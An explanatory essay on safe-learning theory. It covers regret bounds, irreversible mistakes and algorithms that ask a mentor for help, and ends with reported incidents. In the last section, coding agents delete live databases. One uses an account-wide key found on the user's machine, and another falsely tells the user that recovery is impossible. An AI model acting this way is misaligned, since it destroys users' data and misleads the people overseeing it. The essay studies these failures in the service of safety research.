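# Do real deployment domains satisfy the assumptions behind safe-learning guarantees?

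## Irreversible mistakes and why safe learning needs assumptions

Safe learning is the part of machine-learning theory that studies systems that must avoid certain mistakes while learning how to act. A simulated robot can fall ten thousand times while learning to walk without hurting anyone, but a car learning on a public road could kill a pedestrian with a single mistake. Theorists have recently proved that, under stated assumptions, a learning system can perform nearly as well as a human supervisor even when some mistakes are irreversible, while asking for help less and less often.

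It is much less clear whether those assumptions hold where people deploy such systems. Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley, the first author of two of the main papers, lists that question as future work in his February 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He was writing about the assumptions that let a system apply what it learns in one situation to a similar one. But the proofs also assume that a supervisor is available and that the system can learn the supervisor's behaviour, and the question applies equally to those assumptions.

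### Learning by acting

The usual mathematical model of learning by acting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the learner observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action based on it. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and moves to a new state. The next state may be partly random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The learner does not know these probabilities at the start. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in the whole run.

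Theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is the total reward a benchmark policy would have collected from the same start minus the total the learner collected. The benchmark is the best possible policy in the older literature and the mentor's policy in the work on asking for help. A mentor is a person or system that answers the learner's requests, called queries, with the action the mentor would take.

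A learner that starts out ignorant will have some regret. The usual aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that regret per step falls toward zero. If regret after T steps is √T, for example, it is 100 after ten thousand steps and 1,000 after a million, so regret per step drops from 0.01 to 0.001. According to *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a learner converges to optimal play if and only if its regret grows sublinearly.

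That is a statement about averages, though. If each unit of regret in the example were a crash, a thousand crashes in a million decisions would satisfy the bound, and the total would keep rising without limit while the rate fell. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the standard goal therefore rests on the assumption that no catastrophe can happen. They use "catastrophe" to mean any mistake that nobody can repair, whatever its scale, so the term covers a serious medical error as well as an attack on a power grid.

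### Guarantees that rest on recoverable errors

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives the classic regret guarantee. It describes an MDP by its diameter D, which means that for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. With S states and A actions per state, the algorithm's regret after T steps is at most about D·S·√(A·T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound is sublinear in T, but it depends on recoverability because D limits the average time needed to get from a bad state back to a good one. If even one state has no way out, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

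The bound weakens well before that point. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, so the bound is informative only once T is larger than D²·S²·A. With 100 states and 10 actions, that threshold is ten million steps for a diameter of 10 steps and a hundred billion for a diameter of 1,000.

Theorists call an MDP communicating when every state is reachable from every other. Later work has relaxed this condition only slightly. In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) allowed extra states that the learner eventually leaves for good under any policy, and called such MDPs weakly communicating. They went no further because in a general MDP the learner may end up in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards, and then no regret guarantee is possible without changing the criterion. Even *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018)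 has the learner start inside the set of mutually reachable states. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) still describes the weakly communicating case as one of the most general settings in which researchers have positive results.

Resets also make errors recoverable. In episodic learning, each episode starts fresh, as in a board game, so a bad action can spoil at most the rest of its own episode. The standard model of online learning goes further and gives actions no lasting effect, since it evaluates the learner and the benchmark on the same sequence of inputs.

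Physical machines don't fit any of these assumptions very well. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that most of them would break before they had explored a reasonable amount. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving its first 100 trips, and its expected lifetime total never passes 8,910 points, however long the run. A robot that always takes the safe route has earned more than that by trip 112.

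Much depends here on whether the loss is final. If the operator can replace the robot for less than about 900 points, its destruction is a recoverable loss and the direct route is the better choice after all. Plaut makes the same distinction by calling errors irreparable rather than irreversible, because people can adequately repair some things that they cannot reverse.

Some theorists keep irreversible errors in the model and instead weaken the standard a learner must meet. One such standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires a learner to eventually do as well as anyone could from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a learner stuck in a trap meets this standard, because it has no better option there. They also prove that if a learner is asymptotically optimal in every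 computable environment, and its true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated learner is one that no longer has recurring opportunities to bring about its own destruction.

The proof shows that the learner has to keep trying every action, because however often an action has given low reward, there is some computable world in which one more try brings maximal reward from then on. If each dangerous attempt carries at least a probability ε of destruction, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The result limits what a learner can safely aim for, but it does not predict what will happen to any particular robot, because practical systems do not aim at optimality in every computable world.

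### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the problem of irreversible mistakes to an MDP with three states, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner begins in a start state with two actions that it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, and the other leads to Hell, where it is always 0. The learner can never leave either state once it arrives. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), had already used both labels in this sense.

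Two possible worlds are identical except that Action 1 leads to Heaven in the first and Action 2 does in the second. Any learner picks Action 1 with some probability p, which must be the same in both worlds because the learner has seen the same things in both before it chooses. A wrong choice loses one point on every step after the first, or T − 1 points in total. Expected regret is therefore (1 − p)(T − 1) in the first world and p(T − 1) in the second. These sum to T − 1, so in at least one of the worlds expected regret is (T − 1)/2 or more, which is 500 points over 1,001 steps and 5,000 points over 10,001. No algorithm can guarantee regret below about half a point per step, however long the horizon.

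The learner finds out which action was which only after taking one, when it is too late to use the knowledge. Adding a third action, "stay put and earn nothing", would let it avoid Hell. But compared with a benchmark that goes to Heaven, staying put forever loses as much reward as going to Hell.

Each of the assumptions in the literature blocks this argument. If the learner can undo its choice or reset, a wrong first choice loses only a few steps. If it has prior knowledge about the actions, p can differ between the two worlds. If it can ask a mentor who knows the right action, it can copy the answer after a single query and have no regret. Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor but no prior knowledge, which is a severe starting point. A language model that writes code, for example, has read a lot about deleted databases before it gets access to one. The Heaven or Hell problem therefore proves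 that a guarantee needs some assumption, but it doesn't show how dangerous a real domain is, because that depends on what the system already knows.

### What follows when a premise fails

Under a safe-learning theorem, regret and the number of queries both grow sublinearly if certain premises hold. If one of those premises fails for a product such as a robotaxi, the theorem gives no reason to trust or distrust the product. The cars may still be very safe because of cautious engineering, low speeds or long testing, but the evidence for that has to come from crash records and trials.

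Some false assumptions do more damage than others. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption of a world without traps with the common assumption that noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. An algorithm built for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise. An algorithm built for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because its designers assumed such failures couldn't happen. The diameter bound can weaken gradually or fail completely, since a slower route back raises D and loosens the bound, while a missing route removes it. When an assumption is only roughly true, it would therefore be useful to know whether to expect a gradual loss or a complete failure.

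### The model in three domains

Robotaxis, clinical systems and coding agents are natural test cases, because in all three a person can be on hand to step in. Plaut and colleagues themselves give the examples of a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous car. A rough translation into the terms of the model looks like this:

| | Robotaxi | Treatment or diagnosis system | Coding agent |
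|---|---|---|---|
| State | Sensor readings, map, speed and route | Patient record, test results, scans, current treatment | The task, the files, the output of earlier commands, the agent's permissions |
| Action | Steer, brake, proceed, pull over | Recommend a drug or dose, report a finding, order a test | Edit a file, run a command, call an outside service |
| Mentor | Remote assistant | Clinician | Developer |
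| Query | Asking how to pass a blocked lane | Referring an unclear scan to a radiologist | Asking before changing a database |
| Catastrophe | A collision that kills or maims | A fatal dose, or a cancer missed until it is untreatable | Deleting the only copy of some data, or leaking a secret |

The definition covers every entry in the last row, though they differ enormously in severity. It counts deleting the only copy of a student's thesis as a catastrophe, but not a bug that takes a hundred engineers a day to undo.

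The state is harder to specify than the table suggests. In an MDP, it must contain everything relevant to what happens next. Sensors miss a child behind a parked van, and a patient's record may omit a drug bought over the counter. A coding agent may see no sign that the database it is about to clear serves live customers. Plaut and colleagues list total observability among the standard but limiting assumptions of their proof, and this assumption is doubtful in these domains even before we consider the mentor.

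Someone also has to decide what counts as one step. For a car, it could be each steering adjustment, made many times a second, or each manoeuvre. For a clinical system, it could be each scan or each course of treatment. The horizon T depends on that choice, and so does the number of queries that a sublinear bound permits.

The learner is also not always the software that acts. If a company changes its driving software only through periodic releases, a remote assistant's answer cannot change how the car behaves later until the next release comes out. Until then, the cars will keep sending questions that someone has already answered. The learner, in the theorem's sense, is then the whole cycle of driving, logging and retraining.

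## What the ask-for-help theorems assume and prove

One query solves the Heaven or Hell problem because only one decision in it matters. A car or a coding agent keeps meeting new situations, though, and if it asked about every one, it would save its mentor no work. Theorists therefore want the learner to do nearly as well as the mentor while its number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps.

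### A mentor is not enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., ICML 2025) shows that, in general, no algorithm can meet both goals. In its model, every action in every state has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's. A regret of 1 means that the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the learner certainly will not. The paper proves that if the number of queries an algorithm makes grows sublinearly with the horizon, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as the horizon grows.

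The proof uses a simple world with two actions, where the state is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh at every step. It divides this interval into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which action is right there. The right action is always safe, while the wrong action is safe only at the edges of its section. Its risk of catastrophe rises toward the middle, where it reaches L/(2f). L is the maximum rate at which risk can change with distance. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can switch from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. An answer from the mentor in one section therefore gives no information about any other section.

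The proof sets the number of sections between the number of queries and the number of steps, T, at the square root of their product. If there were fewer sections than queries, the learner could ask once in each and then act perfectly. If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong action would be so mild that a learner that chose wrongly every time would still survive with a probability of about e^(−L/4), or 78% when L is 1.

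Suppose L is 1 and the learner may make T^(2/3) queries. Over a million steps, it has 10,000 queries for 100,000 sections, so at least 90% of the sections never get one. In those sections the learner has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 400,000, and the learner takes more than 400,000 of them, so its chance of surviving the run is roughly a third. Over a trillion steps, with 100 million queries, its chance is a few in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive both runs.

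The theorem holds even if the learner knows L and the entire sequence of states in advance. The learner's only difficulty is that the mentor's behaviour could follow any of 2^f patterns. Few real mentors are as unpredictable as a series of coin tosses, so the result doesn't predict how any actual product will perform. But it does mean that a positive theorem has to restrict the mentor's policy somehow.

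### Local generalization

The coin-toss world already gives the learner one kind of help, since the danger of an action changes gradually from state to state. Plaut and colleagues call the general form of this assumption local generalization. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action a in state s. States are points in a space of n dimensions, and ‖s − s′‖ is the straight-line distance between two of them. The assumption is that there is some number L such that, for every pair of states s and s′,

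|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

The first term on the left is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in state s with the mentor's action for s, and the second is the chance in the same state with the action the mentor would have taken in s′. If L is 2 and the two states are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action for s′ in s changes the risk by at most two percentage points. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the inequality has no effect when the states are more than 1/L apart.

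The mentor may act differently in s and s′, but if the two states are neighbours, both actions must be almost equally safe there. States can be encoded in any way, not only by physical position, so the assumption can hold under one encoding and fail under another.

Local generalization is not sufficient for a guarantee, since the coin-toss world satisfies it, but some form of it is necessary. Plaut and colleagues consider a world where any departure from the mentor's action is certain to cause catastrophe, so the learner must complete the whole run without a mistake. They prove that no algorithm with sublinear queries can do this in general, even when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is easy to learn by ordinary standards. A working guarantee needs both a limit on the policy class, to keep mistakes few, and local generalization, to limit the harm from each mistake.

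### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* puts a safety check around an ordinary learning algorithm. Plaut and colleagues call the ordinary algorithm the default, and it takes no account of danger. In the concrete version for two actions, each step goes as follows:

1. The learner observes the current state.
2. The default algorithm proposes an action. It keeps a weight for each policy in (a finite approximation of) the policy class, and picks each action with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind it.
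3. The learner searches its memory for earlier states in which the mentor chose that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
4. If that distance is greater than a threshold ε, or if there is no such state, the learner treats the current state as out-of-distribution. It queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the state and the answer to its memory.
5. If the distance is ε or less, the learner takes the proposed action.
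6. Whatever the distance, the learner also asks with probability k/T, where k is a budget of random queries. It uses the answer to cut the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.

The memory search in step 3 covers only states where the mentor took the action that the default algorithm now proposes. If the algorithm proposes to accelerate, a very similar state in which the mentor braked does not count, and the learner may act alone only if the mentor accelerated in some other nearby state.

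The random queries in step 6 give the learner a fair sample of the run, so its error rate on those steps is an unbiased estimate of its overall error rate. If it asked only in strange states, it would learn only how the mentor behaves there. When a random query falls on a familiar state, the algorithm still takes the proposed action, even though it now has the mentor's answer. This keeps the proof simple, but a real system would presumably use the answer.

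A practical version would need other changes too. The finite approximation of the policy class may contain up to (41T)^d policies, where T is the number of steps and d measures how varied the class is. For 10,000 steps, that is 410,000 policies if d is 1 and about 10^56 if d is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### From counting mistakes to surviving traps

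The proof uses three reductions. A reduction turns an algorithm for an easier problem into an algorithm for a harder one and shows how much the guarantee weakens as a result.

The starting point is the standard online prediction problem, in which the learner guesses the mentor's action at every step and then sees the right answer. Mistakes do no lasting harm here, and the aim is only to make few of them. If the policy class contains a policy that is always right, there are algorithms that make at most about d·log T + 1/σ mistakes in T steps. The number d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns of behaviour a class contains, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how evenly chance spreads the states. (A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, removes the need for σ.)

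In the first reduction, the learner sees the answer on only k of the T steps, chosen at random, and makes about d·log k + 1/σ mistakes on those. Because the steps are random, it errs at the same rate on the others, so it makes about (T/k)·(d·log k + 1/σ) mistakes over all T steps.

The second reduction bounds the added risk of catastrophe. On an out-of-distribution step, a mistaken proposal does no harm because the learner takes the mentor's action instead. On a familiar step, the learner has a precedent within ε for whatever it does, so by local generalization a mistake adds at most L·ε to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times L·ε. Plaut and colleagues' *Avoiding Catastrophe* also shows that, on the states the learner meets, the difference between the mentor's and the learner's chances of surviving the run can't exceed this bound.

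The safety check must not generate too many queries of its own. The proof divides the out-of-distribution queries into two groups. In the first group, the default algorithm had proposed the wrong action, and the bound on mistakes already limits how often this happens. In the second, it had proposed the right action, but memory held no earlier state with the same answer within ε. Any two states in the second group with the same answer must therefore be more than ε apart, and a bounded space can hold only a limited number of such states. In one dimension, with a range of length 1 and ε of 0.01, about 100 fit for each action.

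The third reduction turns a guarantee about catastrophe into one about reward in an MDP, where the learner's actions affect which states it meets later. The mentor's run and the learner's run start in the same state but may later reach different ones. If the mentor would have reached Heaven and the learner is in Hell, the learner loses a point on every remaining step, even if it does what the mentor would do in Hell.

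The proof limits the drift by using the fact that the learner never observes rewards or risks. The learner's behaviour therefore can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the second reduction holds at once for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can then define "avoiding catastrophe" as landing in any chosen set of states. So at each step, the probability of being in any given set of states is at most R higher for the mentor than for the learner, where R is the total added risk. With rewards between 0 and 1, this difference lowers the learner's expected reward relative to the mentor's by at most R per step and T·R over the run.

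For this argument, local generalization has to cover more than danger. If P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s, the requirement becomes

‖P(s, m(s)) − P(s, m(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where the distance on the left is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of next states. This is a much stronger demand. Suppose a driver can pass an obstacle safely on either side, and would go left in one state and right in a state very close to it. The two actions are equally safe, but they lead to entirely different next states, so the total variation distance is 1 and the requirement fails. In a world without any randomness the distance is always 0 or 1, so a borrowed action from any state closer than 1/L must lead to exactly the same next state as the right one. The theorem about avoiding catastrophe doesn't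 need this stronger requirement, but the theorem about reward does.

With k set to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), Plaut and colleagues obtain their final bounds. Leaving out constants, these are

regret: L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d·log T + 1/σ)

queries: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

where D is the largest distance between any two states in the run, and Dⁿ stands for its average over possible runs. Both are sublinear for every n, although the exponent is 3/4 in one dimension and already 21/22 in ten. As far as the four researchers know, this is the first sublinear regret bound for MDPs that have both irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

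### An example in one dimension

Suppose the states lie on a line of length 1, there are two actions, d and σ both equal 1, and all constants are dropped. For 10,000 steps, the formulas give 1,000 random queries and a threshold of 0.01. The number of mistakes is then at most 10 × (ln 1,000 + 1), or about 79. Each mistake adds at most 0.01L to the risk, so the total is at most about 0.79L. The table covers longer runs.

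| Steps (T) | Random queries (k) | Threshold (ε) | Mistakes | Total added risk | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 79 | 0.79L | about 1,300 (13% of steps) |
| 1 million | 31,600 | 0.001 | 359 | 0.36L | about 34,000 (3.4%) |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.0001 | 1,482 | 0.15L | about 1.02 million (1.0%) |

The learner makes more mistakes in a longer run, but the risk each one adds falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. Between the first row and the last, mistakes increase about 19-fold while the risk from each falls 100-fold. The total risk of catastrophe, and not only the risk per step, can therefore tend to zero as the horizon grows.

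The bound tends to zero slowly. If L is 1, the bound for 10,000 steps allows the learner a chance of catastrophe 79 percentage points higher than the mentor's, and it falls below one percentage point only after about 35 trillion steps. If L is 10, the bound exceeds 1 in every row of the table, so it rules nothing out. Multiplying by T gives the bound on lost reward, which for L = 1 is about 7,900 of a possible 10,000 points in the shortest run and 15 million of 100 million in the longest. These worst-case figures omit constants, so the trend is more informative than any single entry.

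The random query rate is lower in longer runs because the learner knows the run's length from the start, but it stays constant within each run. A learner with a horizon of 10,000 asks random questions at a steady rate of 10% from the first step to the last. Only its out-of-distribution queries become less frequent as its memory fills up.

Safety also trades off against supervision. Total risk falls faster with the earlier algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, as T^(−1/3) in one dimension compared with T^(−1/4) for the newer one (ignoring logarithms). But the earlier algorithm needs T^(5/6) queries rather than T^(3/4), or about 4.6 million instead of 1 million over 100 million steps.

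### Bayesian learners that ask

Other theorists have proved guarantees that don't need a measure of distance. Their learners are Bayesian: they start with a list of possible models, give each a prior probability, and update these probabilities as evidence comes in. Roughly, such a learner asks for help when models it still considers plausible imply different actions.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for a learner that can hand over individual decisions to an advisor (the mentor). The learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and one of them must be true. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, but it can choose badly most of the time as long as it takes an optimal action with at least some fixed minimum probability in every state.

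The learner works in short intervals. At the start of each one, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks every other hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, and it delegates the decision if the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them. This keeps the learner safe as long as it hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis, because an action that the real advisor sometimes takes can't lead into a trap. Whatever the advisor then does is evidence about which hypothesis is right, because the advisor has a reasonable chance of taking the action under the learner's chosen hypothesis and no chance under another.

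Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy rather than the advisor's, so the learner can outperform its advisor. If H is the effective horizon (the number of steps over which future rewards still count for much), total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as only H^(1/4). But both bounds contain a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With a thousand hypotheses, that factor is about 32,000, and the regret bound gives no information until H exceeds roughly 10^18 steps. The proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, acknowledges "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". It also mentions a variant in which the learner can prevent catastrophes that the advisor alone could not.

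*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the restriction to finite lists. The true world and the mentor's policy need only belong to countable classes, which can be as broad as all worlds that a computer program could simulate. The learner collects its most probable world-models until they make up a fraction β of its total belief, say 95%, and chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds its own plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

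They prove that the probability of asking tends to zero, and that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The second result offers little protection against irreversible mistakes, since a learner already in Hell is doing as well as anyone could from there. That protection comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened before. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the learner never causes such an event unless the mentor has already caused it.

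The proof compares the true world with an imagined twin that behaves identically until some event E, such as the destruction of a power station, and gives zero reward forever after. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of the learner's belief in the twin to its belief in the true world stays constant. If β is high enough for the learner to take the twin into account, any plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The learner then picks another plan or asks for help, without its designers having to describe E or even think of it.

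The required β depends on the twin's prior probability, because the probability of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by that prior. If the learner gives the twin a prior of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so a learner this pessimistic avoids novelty in general. The results about reward and querying describe only the limit of an infinite run, so they can't be used to predict how many questions the learner would ask in its first year. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their learner is computationally intractable unless the class of models is very simple.

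In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent has no rewards and just tries to act as a demonstrator would. The paper assumes only that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known countable class. The environment can be arbitrary, and the demonstrator may act partly at random.

At each step, the imitator takes the most probable models of the demonstrator and, for each action, uses the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose two models are left, one giving braking a probability of 0.9 and accelerating 0.1, and the other giving 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.6 and accelerates with probability 0.1. These add up to 0.7, so it asks for help with probability 0.3. As long as the true model is among those it considers, it never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove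 that the probability of asking tends to zero. They also prove a limit on how likely an event can be with the imitator if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout.

One experiment tested the method on a toy problem with irreversible losses. An imitator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, and a client leaves for good once the recommendations clearly don't match their taste. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the human agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation on only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of the real decisions. The true model was among the candidates in every run, so the experiment can't show what happens when it is missing.

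All three results require the designers to have allowed for the mentor's actual behaviour, and no version of the theory works without that condition. The Bayesian learners don't need local generalization or a distance measure, but their list of hypotheses must contain the truth, and their calculations are feasible only when that list is short or simple. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues can handle infinitely many policies and states, but it too needs a class that contains the mentor's policy.

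### The full list of assumptions

The reward theorem in *Safe Learning* does without several things that one might expect it to need. The learner is never reset, never sees a reward, doesn't know L and has no data before the run starts. The proof does use all of the following:

1. The mentor answers every query before the learner acts. On an out-of-distribution step the learner takes the mentor's own action, so such steps add nothing to the risk. The model contains no delay and no fallback, since the world in effect stands still until the answer arrives.

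2. The mentor is competent. Strictly speaking the theorem holds for any mentor, because regret measures only the gap between mentor and learner. But a mentor who runs a risk of one in 10,000 at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps, and a learner with no regret at all would do equally badly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

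3. The mentor follows one fixed policy, with one action for each state. This is why an answer from the tenth step still counts as a precedent at the ten-thousandth. If the mentor changes their mind or picks at random between two good options, old answers may be poor evidence, and possibly no policy in the class will match all of them.

4. The learner knows a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. Some policy in the class then makes no mistakes, which is how the number of mistakes on k queried steps can stay near log k. Without this assumption the usual bound is about √k, and Plaut and colleagues found that too weak to give sublinear regret in MDPs.

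5. The policy class has limited variety, so d is finite. This excludes the coin-toss mentors of the impossibility theorem. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to d.

6. Chance spreads the states out to some degree, unless the class meets the stricter Littlestone condition. Otherwise the environment could keep presenting the few states in which an almost correct policy is wrong. As σ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

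7. Local generalization holds, in the stronger form that covers the whole distribution of next states. It limits the harm from each mistake on a familiar step to L·ε. Without it, a single mistake next to a good precedent could be fatal.

8. The learner measures distance perfectly. It needn't know which encoding satisfies local generalization, but it must get the distance to the nearest relevant precedent right under that encoding. If it reads a distance of 0.5 as 0.005 when the threshold is 0.01, it acts alone, and the limit on the harm rises from 0.01L to 0.5L. Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call a major open problem.

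9. The states lie in a bounded region with a finite number of dimensions. This limits how many states can be more than ε apart, and therefore how many out-of-distribution queries the learner can make before it has covered the space.

10. The learner observes the full state, meaning everything that bears on what happens next or on the mentor's choice. If the mentor can see something that the learner can't, two situations that call for opposite actions may look identical to the learner. They are then at distance zero, and no value of L satisfies the inequality.

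11. The world follows one transition rule throughout, and the rule depends only on the current state and action. The proof uses this to add up, step by step, how far the learner's run can drift from the mentor's. If the rule changes midway, for instance after a software update, an old answer may no longer be safe even in an identical state.

12. There are finitely many actions, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The limit on out-of-distribution queries applies to each action separately, so the total grows with the number of actions. The limit on rewards means that a learner in the wrong state loses at most one point per step.

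13. The learner knows the horizon in advance, because k and ε both depend on it. Plaut and colleagues write that a standard trick removes this requirement, which is to start with a short horizon and restart with double the length each time it runs out. That works well for counting mistakes. For catastrophe it is less reassuring, because the short early phases have the loosest thresholds. Adding up the bounds for all the phases gives a total that never falls below the risk of the first one, however long the run.

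## Can mistakes be undone, and is waiting safe?

A learner needs most of these assumptions only because some of its mistakes are permanent. If it can undo its mistakes, it can learn by ordinary trial and error, without a mentor, a known policy class or a measure of distance. So it makes sense to ask first how many mistakes in each domain are permanent. If some are, it also matters whether the learner can do something safe while it is unsure.

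Reversing an action is different from repairing the harm it caused. A shop that charges a customer twice can repair the harm with a refund, even though the second charge still happened. A doctor can stop a course of the antibiotic gentamicin at any time, but that won't restore hearing the drug has already destroyed.

An undo option also has a deadline. If a hosting company keeps deleted data for 48 hours, a deletion on Friday evening becomes permanent unless someone notices it by Sunday evening. Suppose a coding agent makes an average of one destructive error in every 10,000 actions, and people notice and reverse 99% of these errors in time. That leaves an average of one permanent error per million actions, and a 63% chance of at least one permanent error in a million actions. Good recovery tools make traps much rarer, but the classic regret bounds assume there are none.

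### What software can and can't take back

Software has the best recovery tools of the three domains. Version control keeps earlier versions of a file, and a backup is a separate copy of data. A sandbox lets an agent run commands without touching anything outside it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from other companies' use of its models in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or contacting an outside service. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call from its context.

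That share is about 8,000 actions, most of which were presumably not mistakes. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, but if they were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The sample gives extra weight to tasks with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, which may lower the overall share.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic could judge these calls only one at a time. An agent that deletes both the original data and its backup has destroyed the data, but each deletion looks reversible by itself because it would lose nothing if the other copy still existed. Anthropic also had limited knowledge of its customers' systems, so the classifier often lacked the information to determine whether a backup existed. The 0.8% is best read as a rough estimate of how many actions look irreversible from the agent's side.

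Backups don't help with actions that reach other people. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but a cryptocurrency payment comes back only if the recipient returns it. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading was among the most independent kinds of agent activity that Anthropic found, though it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. A company can replace leaked passwords but not leaked medical histories.

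ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a leak of this kind from March 2026. A Meta employee followed an agent's advice on a technical question, which let engineers without authorization see large amounts of sensitive data for over two hours. Meta could close the access, but it couldn't undo any exposure that had already happened.

### When agents deleted data

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that a freeze on all changes was in force. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out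 that Replit's documentation had already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

The deletion was reversible, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on the data. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

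A case from 24 April 2026 came closer to a permanent loss. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, the coding agent Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it deleted the live database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data. The agent found an access key on the user's computer that covered the whole account, and used it to send a delete command straight to Railway's programming interface. Railway's system carried out the command at once. If someone had deleted the data through Railway's website, Railway would have kept it for 48 hours.

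PocketOS had stored its latest backups in the same place as the database. Information Age reported that the most recent other copy was three months old, which left the rental firms without any reservations made since then. Railway, which also keeps disaster backups at another site, later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. The recovery couldn't undo the disruption to the rental firms, which had worked for days without their records. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however the command is sent.

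The same deletion was reversible through the website but immediate through the programming interface. The agent would have needed that difference in its state description to know how dangerous its action was. This is one way the assumption of full observability fails in practice.

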